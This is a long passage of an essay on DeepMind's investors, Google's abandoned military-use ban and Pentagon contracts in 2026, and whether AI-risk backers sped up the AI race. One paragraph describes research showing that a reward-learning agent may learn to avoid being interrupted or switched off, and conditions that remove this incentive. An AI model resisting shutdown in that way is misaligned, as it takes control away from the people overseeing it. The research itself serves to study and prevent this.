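The ban Hassabis described covered all "military or intelligence purposes", which is broad enough that it would rule out a program that schedules repairs to army lorries as well as one that selects targets.

Google and DeepMind made narrower promises in public in 2018. After its staff protested against its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons designed mainly to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. That year DeepMind, Hassabis and Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, signed a pledge to take no part in making or using lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. None of these commitments ruled out all military work, and in December 2022 Google won a share of the Pentagon's $9bn cloud computing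 contract, according to The Next Web.

The 2014 ban became harder to apply in 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind. The new unit builds Gemini, the model behind many of Google's products. As a result, "technology coming out of DeepMind," which had once meant the work of a small research company, could now cover most of the AI that Google sold.

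On 4 February 2025 Google removed the passages on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, citing global competition for leadership in AI. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. Later that month he told Axios that "our values and our intent has not changed" and that the benefits of any use would have to substantially outweigh the risks (*Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*, 2025). Turner quotes another interview in which Hassabis said nothing about the principles had changed, and points out that this cannot be true because Google had deleted two prohibitions.

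Hassabis may have meant that the same people would make the same choices without a written rule, but a written rule is most useful when people change their minds, leave or come under pressure. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* concluded in 2025 that the pledge he had won from Google when it bought DeepMind "is no more".

In early 2026, the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk, which damaged its business with other customers. Turner sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight that Google could offer instead. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never answered Turner.

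On 27 April, more than 600 Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. The signatories came from Google DeepMind and other divisions and included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reported that Google extended its Pentagon contract to classified networks the same day.

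According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed': Google DeepMind Scientists Revolt Over Secret Pentagon Deal*, the contract bars autonomous weapons and mass surveillance by AI if they lack human oversight, although Turner describes it as having no restrictions on either. Google also accepted that it could not control or veto the Pentagon's lawful decisions. In an X post quoted by Fortune (2026), Turner wrote that Google had committed to changing its safety filters at the government's request. The contract therefore appears to include a restriction that Google has little power to enforce.

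On 1 May the US Department of War named Google among eight companies with agreements to provide AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Seven other companies were ready to take Google's place, so refusing might not have changed much for the Pentagon. A defender of the deal could make this point using Tallinn's displacement argument, but it is a poor reason for breaking a promise, because Google already knew in 2014 that armies could buy technology from someone else.

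DeepMind's staff continued to object. In May, its British workers began trying to form a union (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Two more researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October. Biddle (2026) stresses in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Liguori left because of current military contracts, not out of fear of an AI apocalypse. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have little ability to see how the Pentagon used its AI (IBTimes UK, *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*).

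Google responded that it reviews its public-sector contracts against its acceptable use policies and AI principles, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. But it had removed the weapons clause from those AI principles 20 months earlier.

It is still unclear how the 2014 ban ended legally. The clause may have expired, Google and DeepMind may have agreed to change it, or Google may have broken it without anyone trying to enforce it. Turner thinks Google DeepMind "broke its founding promise". That is fair given how Hassabis stated the promise, but only the text of the agreement could establish a breach of contract.

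### Why the terms did not bind Google

Secrecy made both terms easier to abandon. The staff who opposed the Pentagon contract could not quote the 2014 agreement and had to rely on Hassabis's memory of it. Outsiders could not tell whether the ethics board had missed a required meeting. By contrast, Google had published its 2018 principles, so people noticed at once when it deleted part of them. Criticism did not make Google restore the passages, however, so publishing the 2014 terms would probably have made breaking them harder without preventing it.

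The terms also needed someone outside Google who could enforce them. Hodson's source describes a contract between Google and DeepMind, but after the sale Google owned DeepMind. All six of DeepMind's directors had resigned, and a sole shareholder can appoint and remove a British company's directors. DeepMind could therefore sue Google only if directors whom Google could dismiss decided to. Google could also have had both companies agree to change the contract.

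Lawyers can avoid this problem in several ways. The founders could have signed the contract as individuals. English law also lets a contract give enforceable rights to someone who has not signed it, such as a charity or a former shareholder like Tallinn. A trust could have held a special share in DeepMind that carried a veto over military work. The barristers may have included such a provision, which would explain why Hodson's source thought the agreement was so strong. If they did, nobody is known to have used it when Google ended the autonomy talks or signed the Pentagon contract.

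The board's members could exchange opinions, but none was well placed to judge impartially because they had other interests to protect. Google's executives answered to its shareholders. The founders worked for Google and stood to lose money if they left. Hodson estimates that Hassabis's stock was worth about £100m, and a source told him that Alphabet had delayed the founders' final payments by two years. Metz and colleagues report that when the founders tried to break away in 2017, Google raised their pay and their staff's. Musk had wanted to own DeepMind himself and soon backed a rival.

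Google's reasons for keeping its promises also grew weaker. A company tends to keep a promise that no court can enforce only while breaking it would do the company more harm than keeping it. In 2014 the terms barely restricted Google, because DeepMind had no AGI and nothing to sell to an army. Breaking them could have been very expensive. Google had paid $650m for a company with about 75 employees, nearly $9m each, and much of that value would have disappeared if the founders had left and taken their colleagues with them.

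By 2026 bargaining power had shifted from DeepMind to Google. DeepMind had needed Google to cover losses of £282m in 2017 and £477m in 2019, and its models had become central to Google's business. In his longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner judged that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit. DeepMind had fewer than 100 employees in 2013. The Pentagon deals were reportedly worth up to $200m each, a small sum for Google, but Anthropic's experience suggested that refusing could cost much more than the contract was worth.

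Turner focused on Dean because he thought a few people were still hard to replace. He asked Dean to use his influence to stop the deal, and believes Dean never threatened to leave. Dean did leave Google later in 2026, though no public evidence shows that he left because of the Pentagon contract. Google had already signed the contract by then, so his departure could no longer help the staff negotiate better terms.

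### Whether the terms did any good

People worried about existential risk welcomed the ethics board. In 2014, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute praised Google's decision as a positive step. Tallinn was more measured in 2017, calling such boards "a partial solution". He thought giving control of powerful AI to the highest bidder was unlikely to lead to a good future, and he was particularly concerned about an arms race in autonomous weapons.

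Hassabis now puts more faith in his own position than in written guarantees. He told Mallaby that he had first wanted to make DeepMind safe in a "trustless" way, meaning one that would work even if the two sides did not trust each other. He later decided to focus on building real trust, so that he would be part of the discussion when a safety question came up. Someone in his position can hear about a project early and argue against it in private, but outsiders would rarely learn of it if he succeeded.

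Turner answers that Hassabis took part in discussions of the Pentagon contract, yet Google still gave its worried employees no binding concessions. He allows that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but thinks the terms were close to the worst he could have imagined. This is strong evidence about Hassabis's influence on the decision that mattered most to Turner, but weaker evidence about his influence on research and product releases, where he has more authority and the US government was not applying pressure.

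DeepMind's internal reviews seem to have affected some decisions. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* reports that the company's Institutional Review Committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* says that a Responsibility and Safety Council now reviews the company's research and projects. Two company executives chair the council, so it can improve decisions the company is free to make but is unlikely to stop one that Google's leaders are determined to make.

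Google has also turned down some military work. In February 2026, two months before the classified contract, it withdrew from a $100m Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. The withdrawal shows that such reviews can still influence Google, but there is no evidence that the 2014 terms contributed to it. Google's 2018 principles have a clearer origin in the staff protests over Project Maven.

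The military ban seems to have achieved more than the ethics board. DeepMind has no known military projects from its first years under Google, and the ban may have kept its researchers away from such work for much of a decade. The ban's effect is hard to judge, because DeepMind was mostly working on games, energy use and medicine, and many of its researchers would have refused to help an army anyway.

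In 2026 Hassabis proposed a standards body outside the AI companies. Laboratories would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, according to *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a LessWrong commentary on the plan. The commentary compares the proposed body to FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, and argues that AI also needs an equivalent of the SEC, the government agency that supervises FINRA. The proposal would provide the outside reviewers that DeepMind's ethics board lacked, but companies could refuse review as long as it was voluntary.

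## Whether the investments hastened the AI race

Tallinn's and Musk's purchases of DeepMind shares probably did little to speed up AI. Musk may have sped it up more by telling Larry Page about the company, and almost certainly did by helping to found OpenAI as its rival, but he could have done both without investing in DeepMind.

Some critics, many of whom belong to the movement of people worried about AI, make a broader charge against the movement as a whole. They say that people who feared AGI brought the danger nearer by helping to introduce, fund and advertise one of the first companies devoted to building it.

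### The charge

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made this charge in a tweet on 3 February 2023, which the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reproduced. He thought Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, "helped deepmind get funded" when hardly anyone took it seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was answering a man who accused him of endangering humanity, so he had a motive to turn the accusation around. But he knew why he and his colleagues had started OpenAI, and Mallaby also reports that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel.

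A critic on LessWrong developed the argument in 2025, calling the people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic "moderate accelerationists", meaning that they sped AI up while giving safety as their reason. The critic thought the same thing had happened three times, beginning with DeepMind. In this account, founders talk about safety, which attracts worried engineers and investors. The company then comes to depend on a technology giant for money and computers. Its early supporters lose trust in it and back a new company that promises to be more careful. By the critic's reasoning, distrust of DeepMind under Google led to OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI led to Anthropic, so each attempt to find a safer builder added another competitor.

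The strongest case that the investments hastened the AI race rests on the attention that the movement worried about AI risk brought to AGI, rather than on the size of anyone's investment. In 2010 DeepMind needed people to take AGI seriously, and the movement gave it a conference, an audience and a way to reach Thiel. The movement's warnings also advertised the technology, because a machine that could become powerful enough to destroy humanity could also be the most valuable invention in history. A billionaire who hears such a warning may want to own the machine rather than stay away from it. Musk heard the warning from Hassabis, then bought shares in DeepMind, tried to buy the whole company and helped to found a competitor.

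LessWrong readers argued about this in *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities*, a discussion of whether warnings about AI had sped up its arrival. One commenter replied that market forces will eventually produce AGI if it is possible, so it is better for somebody to give a warning even if that speeds things up. The commenter largely concedes the critics' complaint that AGI is coming sooner, and also assumes that the warning does some good, which depends on whether people use the time they have left.

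Tallinn replied to the 2025 post. He said critics usually imply, incorrectly, that AI would be developing much more slowly if he had not invested. He argued that Anthropic would have raised as much from venture capital firms, perhaps on better terms, though he thought it plausible that sympathetic investors had helped it recruit at first. He was defending a later and larger investment, but his argument about money also applies to DeepMind, because Google bought the company long before it had spent what he and Musk put in. His reply is a weaker response to the charge about reputation.

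### The steps from Musk's boast to a race

The most specific version of the charge concerns Musk. It has six steps, some much better supported than others.

| Step | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Musk tells Page about DeepMind | 2012 or 2013 | Several second-hand accounts, which disagree about the circumstances |
| Page approaches Hassabis at Musk's birthday party | June 2013 | Google had probably been pursuing DeepMind for months, so the effect is inferred |
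| Google buys DeepMind and pays for its research | From January 2014 | Well documented |
| Musk hears DeepMind's plans at the ethics board's meeting | August 2015 | The meeting is well documented, but his use of the plans is inferred |
| Musk helps to found OpenAI as a rival | December 2015 | Well documented, partly in his own emails |
| The two laboratories compete, and AI arrives sooner | From 2016 | The rivalry is well documented, but the amount of time is a guess |

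### How Page came to DeepMind

In his LessWrong review of Mallaby's history, Peter McCluskey calls Musk's boast to Page only "possibly important" in prompting Google to buy DeepMind.

In another account, from View from the Wing, Musk and Nosek were flying with Page on a private jet in 2013 when they looked at an update from Hassabis about the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a bat to knock down a wall of bricks. DeepMind's program had taught itself to tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it, where it bounced around and cleared the bricks quickly. Page saw the clip and wanted to know more. Pixelstech's *A Clash of Titans Between Elon Musk and Larry Page* (2023) adds that DeepMind had sent the video to all its investors, and that Page overheard Musk and Nosek discussing it and had the idea of buying the company.

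Neither website is a strong source for a private conversation, but the story matters because Musk's shares have a direct role in it. He received the video because he was an investor. But Nosek would have received it anyway as a DeepMind director and a partner in its largest outside shareholder, so Page could have seen it on the same flight even if Musk had never bought a share.

The dates are also a problem. Three people told Metz and colleagues that Google was already pursuing DeepMind by the end of 2012. If so, neither a flight in 2013 nor a conversation at a party that June can have started the pursuit, though either might have helped by getting Page personally interested in his subordinates' project. If the three sources were wrong by a few months, the flight could have started it.

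Google had other ways to find DeepMind. It was already assembling AI teams, and in March 2013 it bought a small company that Geoffrey Hinton had formed with two of his students. Hinton owned a few DeepMind shares by the time Google bought DeepMind, so he may have known about the company when he joined Google. Facebook was also pursuing DeepMind, apparently without prompting from Musk. Two of the world's richest technology companies were looking for AI researchers, and few groups were as good as DeepMind's. Musk may have brought Google's purchase forward, but Google would very likely have heard of the company eventually without him.

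### What Google's money changed

Google's purchase almost certainly sped up DeepMind's research. In 2019 alone, Google covered a loss more than 11 times the total that investors had put into DeepMind before the sale.

Facebook's bid weakens the claim that this depended on Musk, because DeepMind could have had a rich owner without him. But Facebook might have treated DeepMind differently from Google. McCluskey says Hassabis turned Mark Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. If so, Zuckerberg would probably have spent less on AI. A sale to Facebook might also have alarmed Musk less, since much of his alarm was about Page. If Musk's boasting did tip the sale towards Google, it helped create the situation he later cited as his reason for starting OpenAI.

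### OpenAI as a reaction to DeepMind

In a 2023 interview, Musk recalled staying at Page's house in Palo Alto and talking late into the night about AI safety, which he felt Page did not take seriously enough. He wanted a counterweight to Google and DeepMind, which by his estimate together employed about three-quarters of the world's AI talent and had more money and computers than anyone else. His estimate of their share of talent is probably too high, but it explains why the purchase of DeepMind mattered to him.

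Emails and testimony from the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show how much he thought about Hassabis. Digitpatrox's *Google’s AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk’s head* collects many of them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that Musk was "fixated" on Hassabis. The first question he remembered Musk asking at a dinner about AI was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" Brockman was on the other side of the lawsuit and had a reason to make Musk look obsessed, but Musk's own emails support him. In 2016 Musk told Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, that a dinner with Hassabis before OpenAI's founding had been "extremely alarming". He compared DeepMind to a team in the Super Bowl and OpenAI to one in the Puppy Bowl, a television programme in which puppies play with toys.

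Hassabis felt betrayed. In a passage quoted in the *Book review*, Mallaby writes that Hassabis had invited Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to the ethics board's meeting at SpaceX in good faith. He says they listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard "to double-cross him".

Musk attended the meeting in August 2015 and helped to launch OpenAI that December. There is less reason to think that he needed anything he heard there, because he already had a partner and a plan. Altman had emailed him on 25 May 2015 to suggest a "Manhattan Project for AI" so that someone other than Google would build it first, an email that became public through the lawsuit. Musk had also resented DeepMind since Hassabis refused his offer to buy it. What he heard at SpaceX may still have made him more determined or given him a better idea of how far ahead DeepMind was.

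His investment is an even less likely cause. The shares may have helped keep the two men in touch in 2013, but he had sold them well over a year before the meeting. After the sale, he would have learned anything alarming about DeepMind as a famous acquaintance rather than as an investor.

OpenAI competed with Google for researchers from the start. Fortune reports that Musk's friendship with Page really ended when Musk recruited Sutskever, one of the two students who had joined Google with Hinton.

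### How the rivalry grew

Musk's emails show that competition changed his idea of what a safe laboratory should be. He told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast. He added that it might have been a mistake to set up OpenAI as a non-profit, because the "sense of urgency is not as high". In January 2018 he warned that OpenAI was on a path to certain failure. He and Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, suggested making it part of Tesla to get more resources.

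Other people at OpenAI shared Musk's fear of Hassabis. In 2017, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they too worried about Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship". They thought this was a good reason not to give Musk the control of OpenAI he was asking for, since he could then become a dictator himself. In 2018, Shivon Zilis, then on OpenAI's board, begged Musk to find a way to slow Hassabis down, but Musk doubted that he could.

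By the end of 2018 Musk had given up on OpenAI as a counterweight and planned to use Tesla instead. He estimated that, without a dramatic change, OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google.

He was badly wrong. OpenAI concentrated on language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, and found that they kept improving as it made them larger. McCluskey thinks DeepMind underestimated this around 2019 and fell behind. OpenAI offered GPT-3 to customers in June 2020. The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a history of OpenAI, reports that GPT-3 led DeepMind to put more resources into language models, but that Google's leaders held back until ChatGPT frightened them in late 2022.

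According to the *Book review*, OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Until then, companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models. Mallaby writes that the incentives for gradual progress "crumbled" once consumers had embraced ChatGPT. Five months after the release, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". Google soon merged DeepMind with Google Brain.

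The 2025 critic guesses that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later. Hao's reporting offers some support for this. She found that neither Chinese companies nor Silicon Valley investors were willing to spend huge sums on language models until ChatGPT showed that customers wanted them.

Musk helped to create OpenAI, but his responsibility for this is limited because other people chose the research that started the race. He left the board in February 2018, before OpenAI released its first GPT model. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was among those who pushed hardest to make the models bigger.

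A rough calculation shows why it matters which of Musk's actions a critic has in mind. Suppose OpenAI brought forward ChatGPT by three years, and there was a 50% chance that nobody would have founded OpenAI without Musk. His part in founding it then accounts for an expected 18 months of acceleration. The charge about his boasting involves more steps. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Google would not have bought DeepMind without the boast, and a 50% chance that OpenAI would not have existed without the purchase. Then:

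Expected acceleration = 0.2 × 0.5 × 3 years = 0.3 years

That is less than four months. If there was only a 10% chance that the boast depended on his owning shares, the investment accounts for about 11 days. All these probabilities are invented, and someone who thinks Musk was decisive at every step will get a much larger answer. But each uncertain step reduces the estimated effect, and the effect of the shares depends on all of them.

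### Whether a race was inevitable

Hassabis had hoped to avoid a race by gathering the best AI scientists in one team. Mallaby says Hassabis sometimes imagined them in a secluded research centre, like the one where the Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb. People who believed in this plan saw the founding of OpenAI as the moment everything went wrong.

The plan could work only if nearly all the leading researchers either joined DeepMind and stayed there or stopped their research, which was unlikely even without Musk. AlexNet had come from Hinton's group in Toronto, Facebook had its own laboratory, and in 2017 Google researchers outside DeepMind invented the transformer, the design on which the GPT models are based.

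McCluskey reports that Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable, but McCluskey is not convinced. He objects to the book's claim that competition between the United States and China made it almost impossible to restrain competition among American companies, though he is unsure whether this was Mallaby's own view or Hassabis's. He points out that countries more hostile to each other than these two have agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. He also thinks most of the book's evidence suggests that Altman and Musk started the race for reasons unrelated to China.

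The trial emails support his account of how the race began, since they show that Musk and his colleagues were worried about Hassabis as a rival. They don't show whether somebody else would have started a race a few years later. The nuclear comparison is also less encouraging than McCluskey suggests. Five countries had already built nuclear weapons when the non-proliferation treaty opened for signature in 1968, so the treaty shows that rivals can agree to limit a race already under way, but not that they can avoid one.

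The most defensible position is that some competition was very likely but its timing was not fixed. The remaining question is whether an earlier start did harm. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, has argued that delay is also dangerous. If AI research slows down while computers keep improving, someone can later use all the spare computing power at once and make a sudden leap that nobody is ready for. He guesses that avoiding this did more good than safety researchers could have done with the extra time. The 2025 critic replies that AI companies use spare chips but their demand also leads manufacturers to build more, so an early start increases the computing power available later.

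### Whether worried backers made DeepMind more careful

The opposing claim is that early contact with people who feared AI made DeepMind safer than it would otherwise have been. On this view, someone was going to lead the field, and a company whose founders had spent years talking to Tallinn and Yudkowsky was a better leader than a hedge fund or technology giant that had never thought about the danger. The blog awestover, whose author would rather nobody worked on making AI more powerful, ranks DeepMind second to Anthropic among places for people who insist on doing it, citing both companies' safety teams and many safety-conscious staff. This is one person's opinion, but DeepMind's research gives it some support.

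In 2016 Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong studied how to interrupt a machine that learns from rewards. If people often switch off a robot before it finishes a task, it loses the reward and may learn to avoid being interrupted, which is very close to the laboratory accident that Tallinn feared. Orseau and Armstrong worked out conditions under which a program would learn as though the interruptions had never happened, and so would have no reason to resist them. They found that one common learning method already met these conditions and that another would meet them with a simple change.

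The next year researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI, including Legg, Christiano and Amodei, jointly published a way to teach a program what people want. A person watches pairs of short clips of the program's behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair. A second program learns to predict these choices, and its predictions serve as the first program's reward. The method taught a simulated figure to do a backflip, and people had to judge less than 1% of what the programs did. The paper shows that the two laboratories could cooperate on safety while they competed. But the method later helped make chatbots polite and useful enough to sell, so the 2025 critic counts it as having hastened the race.

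DeepMind's hiring is just as hard to classify. Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety research at OpenAI, joined DeepMind in October 2019. Hao reports that he brought a memo arguing for the benefits of larger language models and circulated it shortly after he arrived. He strengthened DeepMind's safety research but also encouraged the company to follow OpenAI in the work on larger language models that intensified the race.

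None of this evidence connects DeepMind's safety work to its shareholders. Legg had written about dangerous machines before the company existed, and he would probably have wanted a safety team whoever invested. Contact with people worried about AI risk did matter to the research, as Armstrong's part in it shows, but he contributed as a scientist, not an investor. The best case for Tallinn is that his conversations with the founders gave them ideas, introductions or encouragement that nobody recorded. A stronger case would require evidence of a project or researcher that DeepMind took on because of him.

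Some of DeepMind's apparent caution may also have had commercial causes. In January 2016 Hassabis wrote to Musk that publishing the code of advanced AI, as OpenAI then planned to do, was "actually very dangerous". The warning may have been sincere, and people who worry about AI often say the same, but Google also had an interest in keeping its technology private. A few months later, according to Digitpatrox, Brockman told Musk that Google's policy staff were afraid OpenAI would persuade the public that private AI was wrong.

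## How the investors later judged the bet

In April 2023 Tallinn said that his plan to make AI safer by investing in AI companies had failed. He was talking about his investments in many companies, including DeepMind, and he has not publicly said that he regrets buying DeepMind shares. Musk is not known to have said whether his own shares were worth buying, but he came to see DeepMind as a danger and gave far more money to a competitor.

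Both men said they had not invested for profit, so the money they made does not show whether they succeeded. Founders Fund, which did invest for profit, clearly succeeded by that standard.

### "Plan A failed"

In an open letter in March 2023, Tallinn's Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Musk signed the letter, but Anthropic and other laboratories that Tallinn had funded did not.

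A few weeks later Tallinn told Semafor that "Plan A failed". He complained that people at AI companies worried in private but publicly tried to avoid doing anything about it. Semafor's reporter wrote that Tallinn now believed the strategy had been doomed, which goes further than Tallinn's own words.

DeepMind was a small part of the plan, which Semafor reports covered over $100m of investments in more than 100 start-ups. Tallinn's fund probably paid between £0.6m and £1.1m for its DeepMind shares, 1% or 2% of that total, and sold them nine years before the letter.

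DeepMind matters more if Plan A meant only the research laboratories. In *Pausing the AI Revolution*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution from the same spring, Nathan Labenz divided Tallinn's AI investments into dozens of companies that build products with AI and about six that do fundamental research. Tallinn said he had invested in the research companies for influence, not money. He presumably meant these companies by Plan A, and DeepMind was the first of them.

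The letter was an imperfect test of Tallinn's influence, because a laboratory could refuse to sign and still be careful in its work. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Semafor that the company has a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn said Anthropic was far more safety-conscious than any other laboratory he had seen, and that it had delayed its chatbot, Claude, to deal with safety concerns.

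However, signing would have done the laboratories little harm. Tallinn told Hsu in 2026 that a company that pauses alone just drops out of the race, but the letter asked all of them to pause together. He also said the institute had chosen six months partly to make it obvious that no pause was possible without government action, so he can hardly have expected the companies to stop by themselves. He seems to have wanted only their public support for a general pause, and his investments had not secured it.

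By then Tallinn wanted governments to limit the computing power companies could use to train new models. He told Semafor he was not sure Anthropic, or anyone else, should be working on something so dangerous.

### What DeepMind had done for Tallinn

Tallinn told The Cognitive Revolution that he had walked up to Hassabis at a conference and started talking to him. They became friends, and in 2023 Tallinn was still seeing him on about every second trip to London. They were talking before Tallinn owned any shares and long after he had sold them, which weakens his argument that investing gives access, at least for DeepMind. But he probably learned things in two years on the board that a friend would not have heard.

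Tallinn did say that being an investor in DeepMind, and later a director, made it easier to invest in other AI companies. This probably mattered little for Anthropic, his most important later investment. According to Semafor, he had met its co-founder Dario Amodei through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both men were on the call with Karnofsky in May 2011, months before Tallinn invested in DeepMind.

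Tallinn took a different approach at Anthropic. He led its first large funding round despite his worry about "proliferation", but wanted someone he trusted to sit on the board instead of him. He told Hsu in 2026 that being a director would have been a conflict of interest and would have interfered with his work for the Future of Life Institute.

### Whether Tallinn gave up the plan

Tallinn kept investing in AI companies after saying that Plan A had failed. In spring 2024 he said on Hsu's podcast, Manifold, that his strategy was still to have a voice in these companies and displace investors who did not care. He said he was always a small investor because he tried not to speed the companies up. He did own only about 1% of DeepMind, but his claim is hard to reconcile with his leading Anthropic's funding round.

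Tallinn's expectations had fallen, though. When Hsu asked whether he visited Anthropic and told Amodei to stop, he said he did not try because it would not work. He was also moving from only funding safety research towards more direct action, such as promoting legislation. He seems to have meant by "failed" that friendly shareholders were not enough to make AI safe, rather than that investing had been a mistake.

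In 2025 he conceded more to his critics, agreeing that it was fair to judge his investing as a policy that other people like him might also follow, not just as one person's decision. A laboratory can easily replace one worried investor, but it might struggle if all of them stayed away. Still, he did not think the world would obviously be better if he had refused to invest in Anthropic. He described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety.

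DeepMind did modestly well by that standard. One critic counted $41m of grants in 2024 from a fund that handles about half of Tallinn's giving. The $6.5m from his DeepMind shares would have paid for about two months of those grants. The money also came quickly, because Google bought DeepMind only about two years after he first invested. Tallinn admitted, though, that shares in private companies are hard to sell, so the profits may arrive too late to help if AGI comes soon.

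Tallinn expressed no regret about DeepMind in his 2026 interview with Hsu, but nobody asked him about it directly. One interviewer asked whether it was tricky to invest in AI laboratories while advocating AI safety, and he said it was, a little. When asked what he was most proud of, he talked about Skype and his dancing.

### What Musk wrote and what he swore

Musk's opinion of DeepMind after he sold his shares is clearest in private emails made public through his lawsuit against OpenAI. In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, he told Altman and Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes the email, in which he says DeepMind has a "one mind to rule the world philosophy" and that it will be very bad news if the company wins. In December 2018 he wrote that humanity's future was,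 unfortunately, in Hassabis's hands.

Under oath, Musk talked more about Google and Larry Page. In pre-trial testimony in September 2025, he said that Page, fellow Google founder Sergey Brin and Hassabis had done everything they could to keep Ilya Sutskever from leaving for OpenAI.

Musk testified for more than seven hours over three days at the OpenAI trial in April 2026, according to Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026). He told the jury that OpenAI began as a non-profit because he was concerned about safety and did not want companies like Google to have sole control of AI, Bloomberg reported in *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Fortune reports that he cited *Star Trek* as an example of a good future with AI and *Terminator*, which he had also mentioned on television in 2014, as an example of a bad one.

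Musk also testified that he had given OpenAI $38m, nearly eight times what he had paid for his DeepMind shares, and that OpenAI would not exist without him. This testimony helped his case against OpenAI, but it also supports the critics who blame him for starting a race.

Some of the most striking lines from the trial, such as Brockman's "fixated" and Zilis's plea to slow Hassabis down, are not Musk's own words.

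### Musk's interest as a competitor

Musk had a lot at stake in how the jury saw this history. He was seeking up to $134bn in damages, and xAI, which he founded in 2023, competes with both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had sued to slow down a rival, which he denied. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* describes how one of the lawyers also presented documents in court that contradicted his testimony.

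Musk's emails are better evidence that he really feared DeepMind, because he wrote them years before he founded xAI or sued OpenAI. But in the February 2016 email, he was urging his colleagues to do whatever it took to hire the best researchers, which gave him a reason to present DeepMind as a frightening competitor.

xAI makes it harder to tell what Musk objected to. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports his argument that the only way to stop AI from killing everyone was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it. He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. In Bloomberg's account his position was narrower. He said that seeking profit creates "some safety risk", agreed that xAI has the same risk, and objected only to turning a non-profit into a business.

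Musk more consistently opposed Google's control of AI, but his alternatives usually gave control to him. After failing to buy DeepMind, he discussed in 2017 taking a majority stake in a proposed for-profit arm of OpenAI, although he told the jury that new investors would soon have diluted it. When he gave up on OpenAI in 2018, he turned to his own company, Tesla. Robertson (2026), who covered the trial live, reported that OpenAI's lawyer showed Musk an email in which he had told Gabe Newell, head of the games company Valve, about this plan.

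Mallaby counts xAI among the labs whose founders promised to be safer than their rivals, a pattern he calls "competitive safety". He told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that even Musk had repeatedly said he was terrified of existential risk before starting xAI.

*Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that on 18 May 2026 the jury took two hours to decide that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, and did not rule on the merits of his complaint. The verdict therefore did not settle whether he was right about Google or OpenAI. The judge dismissed the case, and Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS.

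### The investors who wanted a return

Founders Fund made around 16 times its money on DeepMind. According to Shortform's (2026) summary of his interview with Ferriss, Mallaby used DeepMind to show that the greatest venture capital returns come from improbable bets. He credited Nosek with championing the investment when most people thought AI was a dead end.

This judgement is Mallaby's. Thiel, Nosek and Horizons Ventures are not known to have said publicly whether they were satisfied with the sale. Nosek may well have had mixed feelings, because he had helped Musk try to stop it.

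Founders Fund may have sold too early. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI's valuation was approaching $1 trillion. If DeepMind had stayed independent and become equally valuable, the fund's stake would be worth about $27bn, even if selling new shares had cut that stake from 27.4% to 2.7%. That is roughly 150 times the $178m the fund received from Google.

Keeping the shares would therefore have been the better bet if this outcome had more than about a 1 in 150 chance, ignoring whatever the fund earned on the $178m in the meantime. It is hard to say whether the chance was that high in 2014, when DeepMind had just struggled to raise a much smaller sum.

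### What Musk learned

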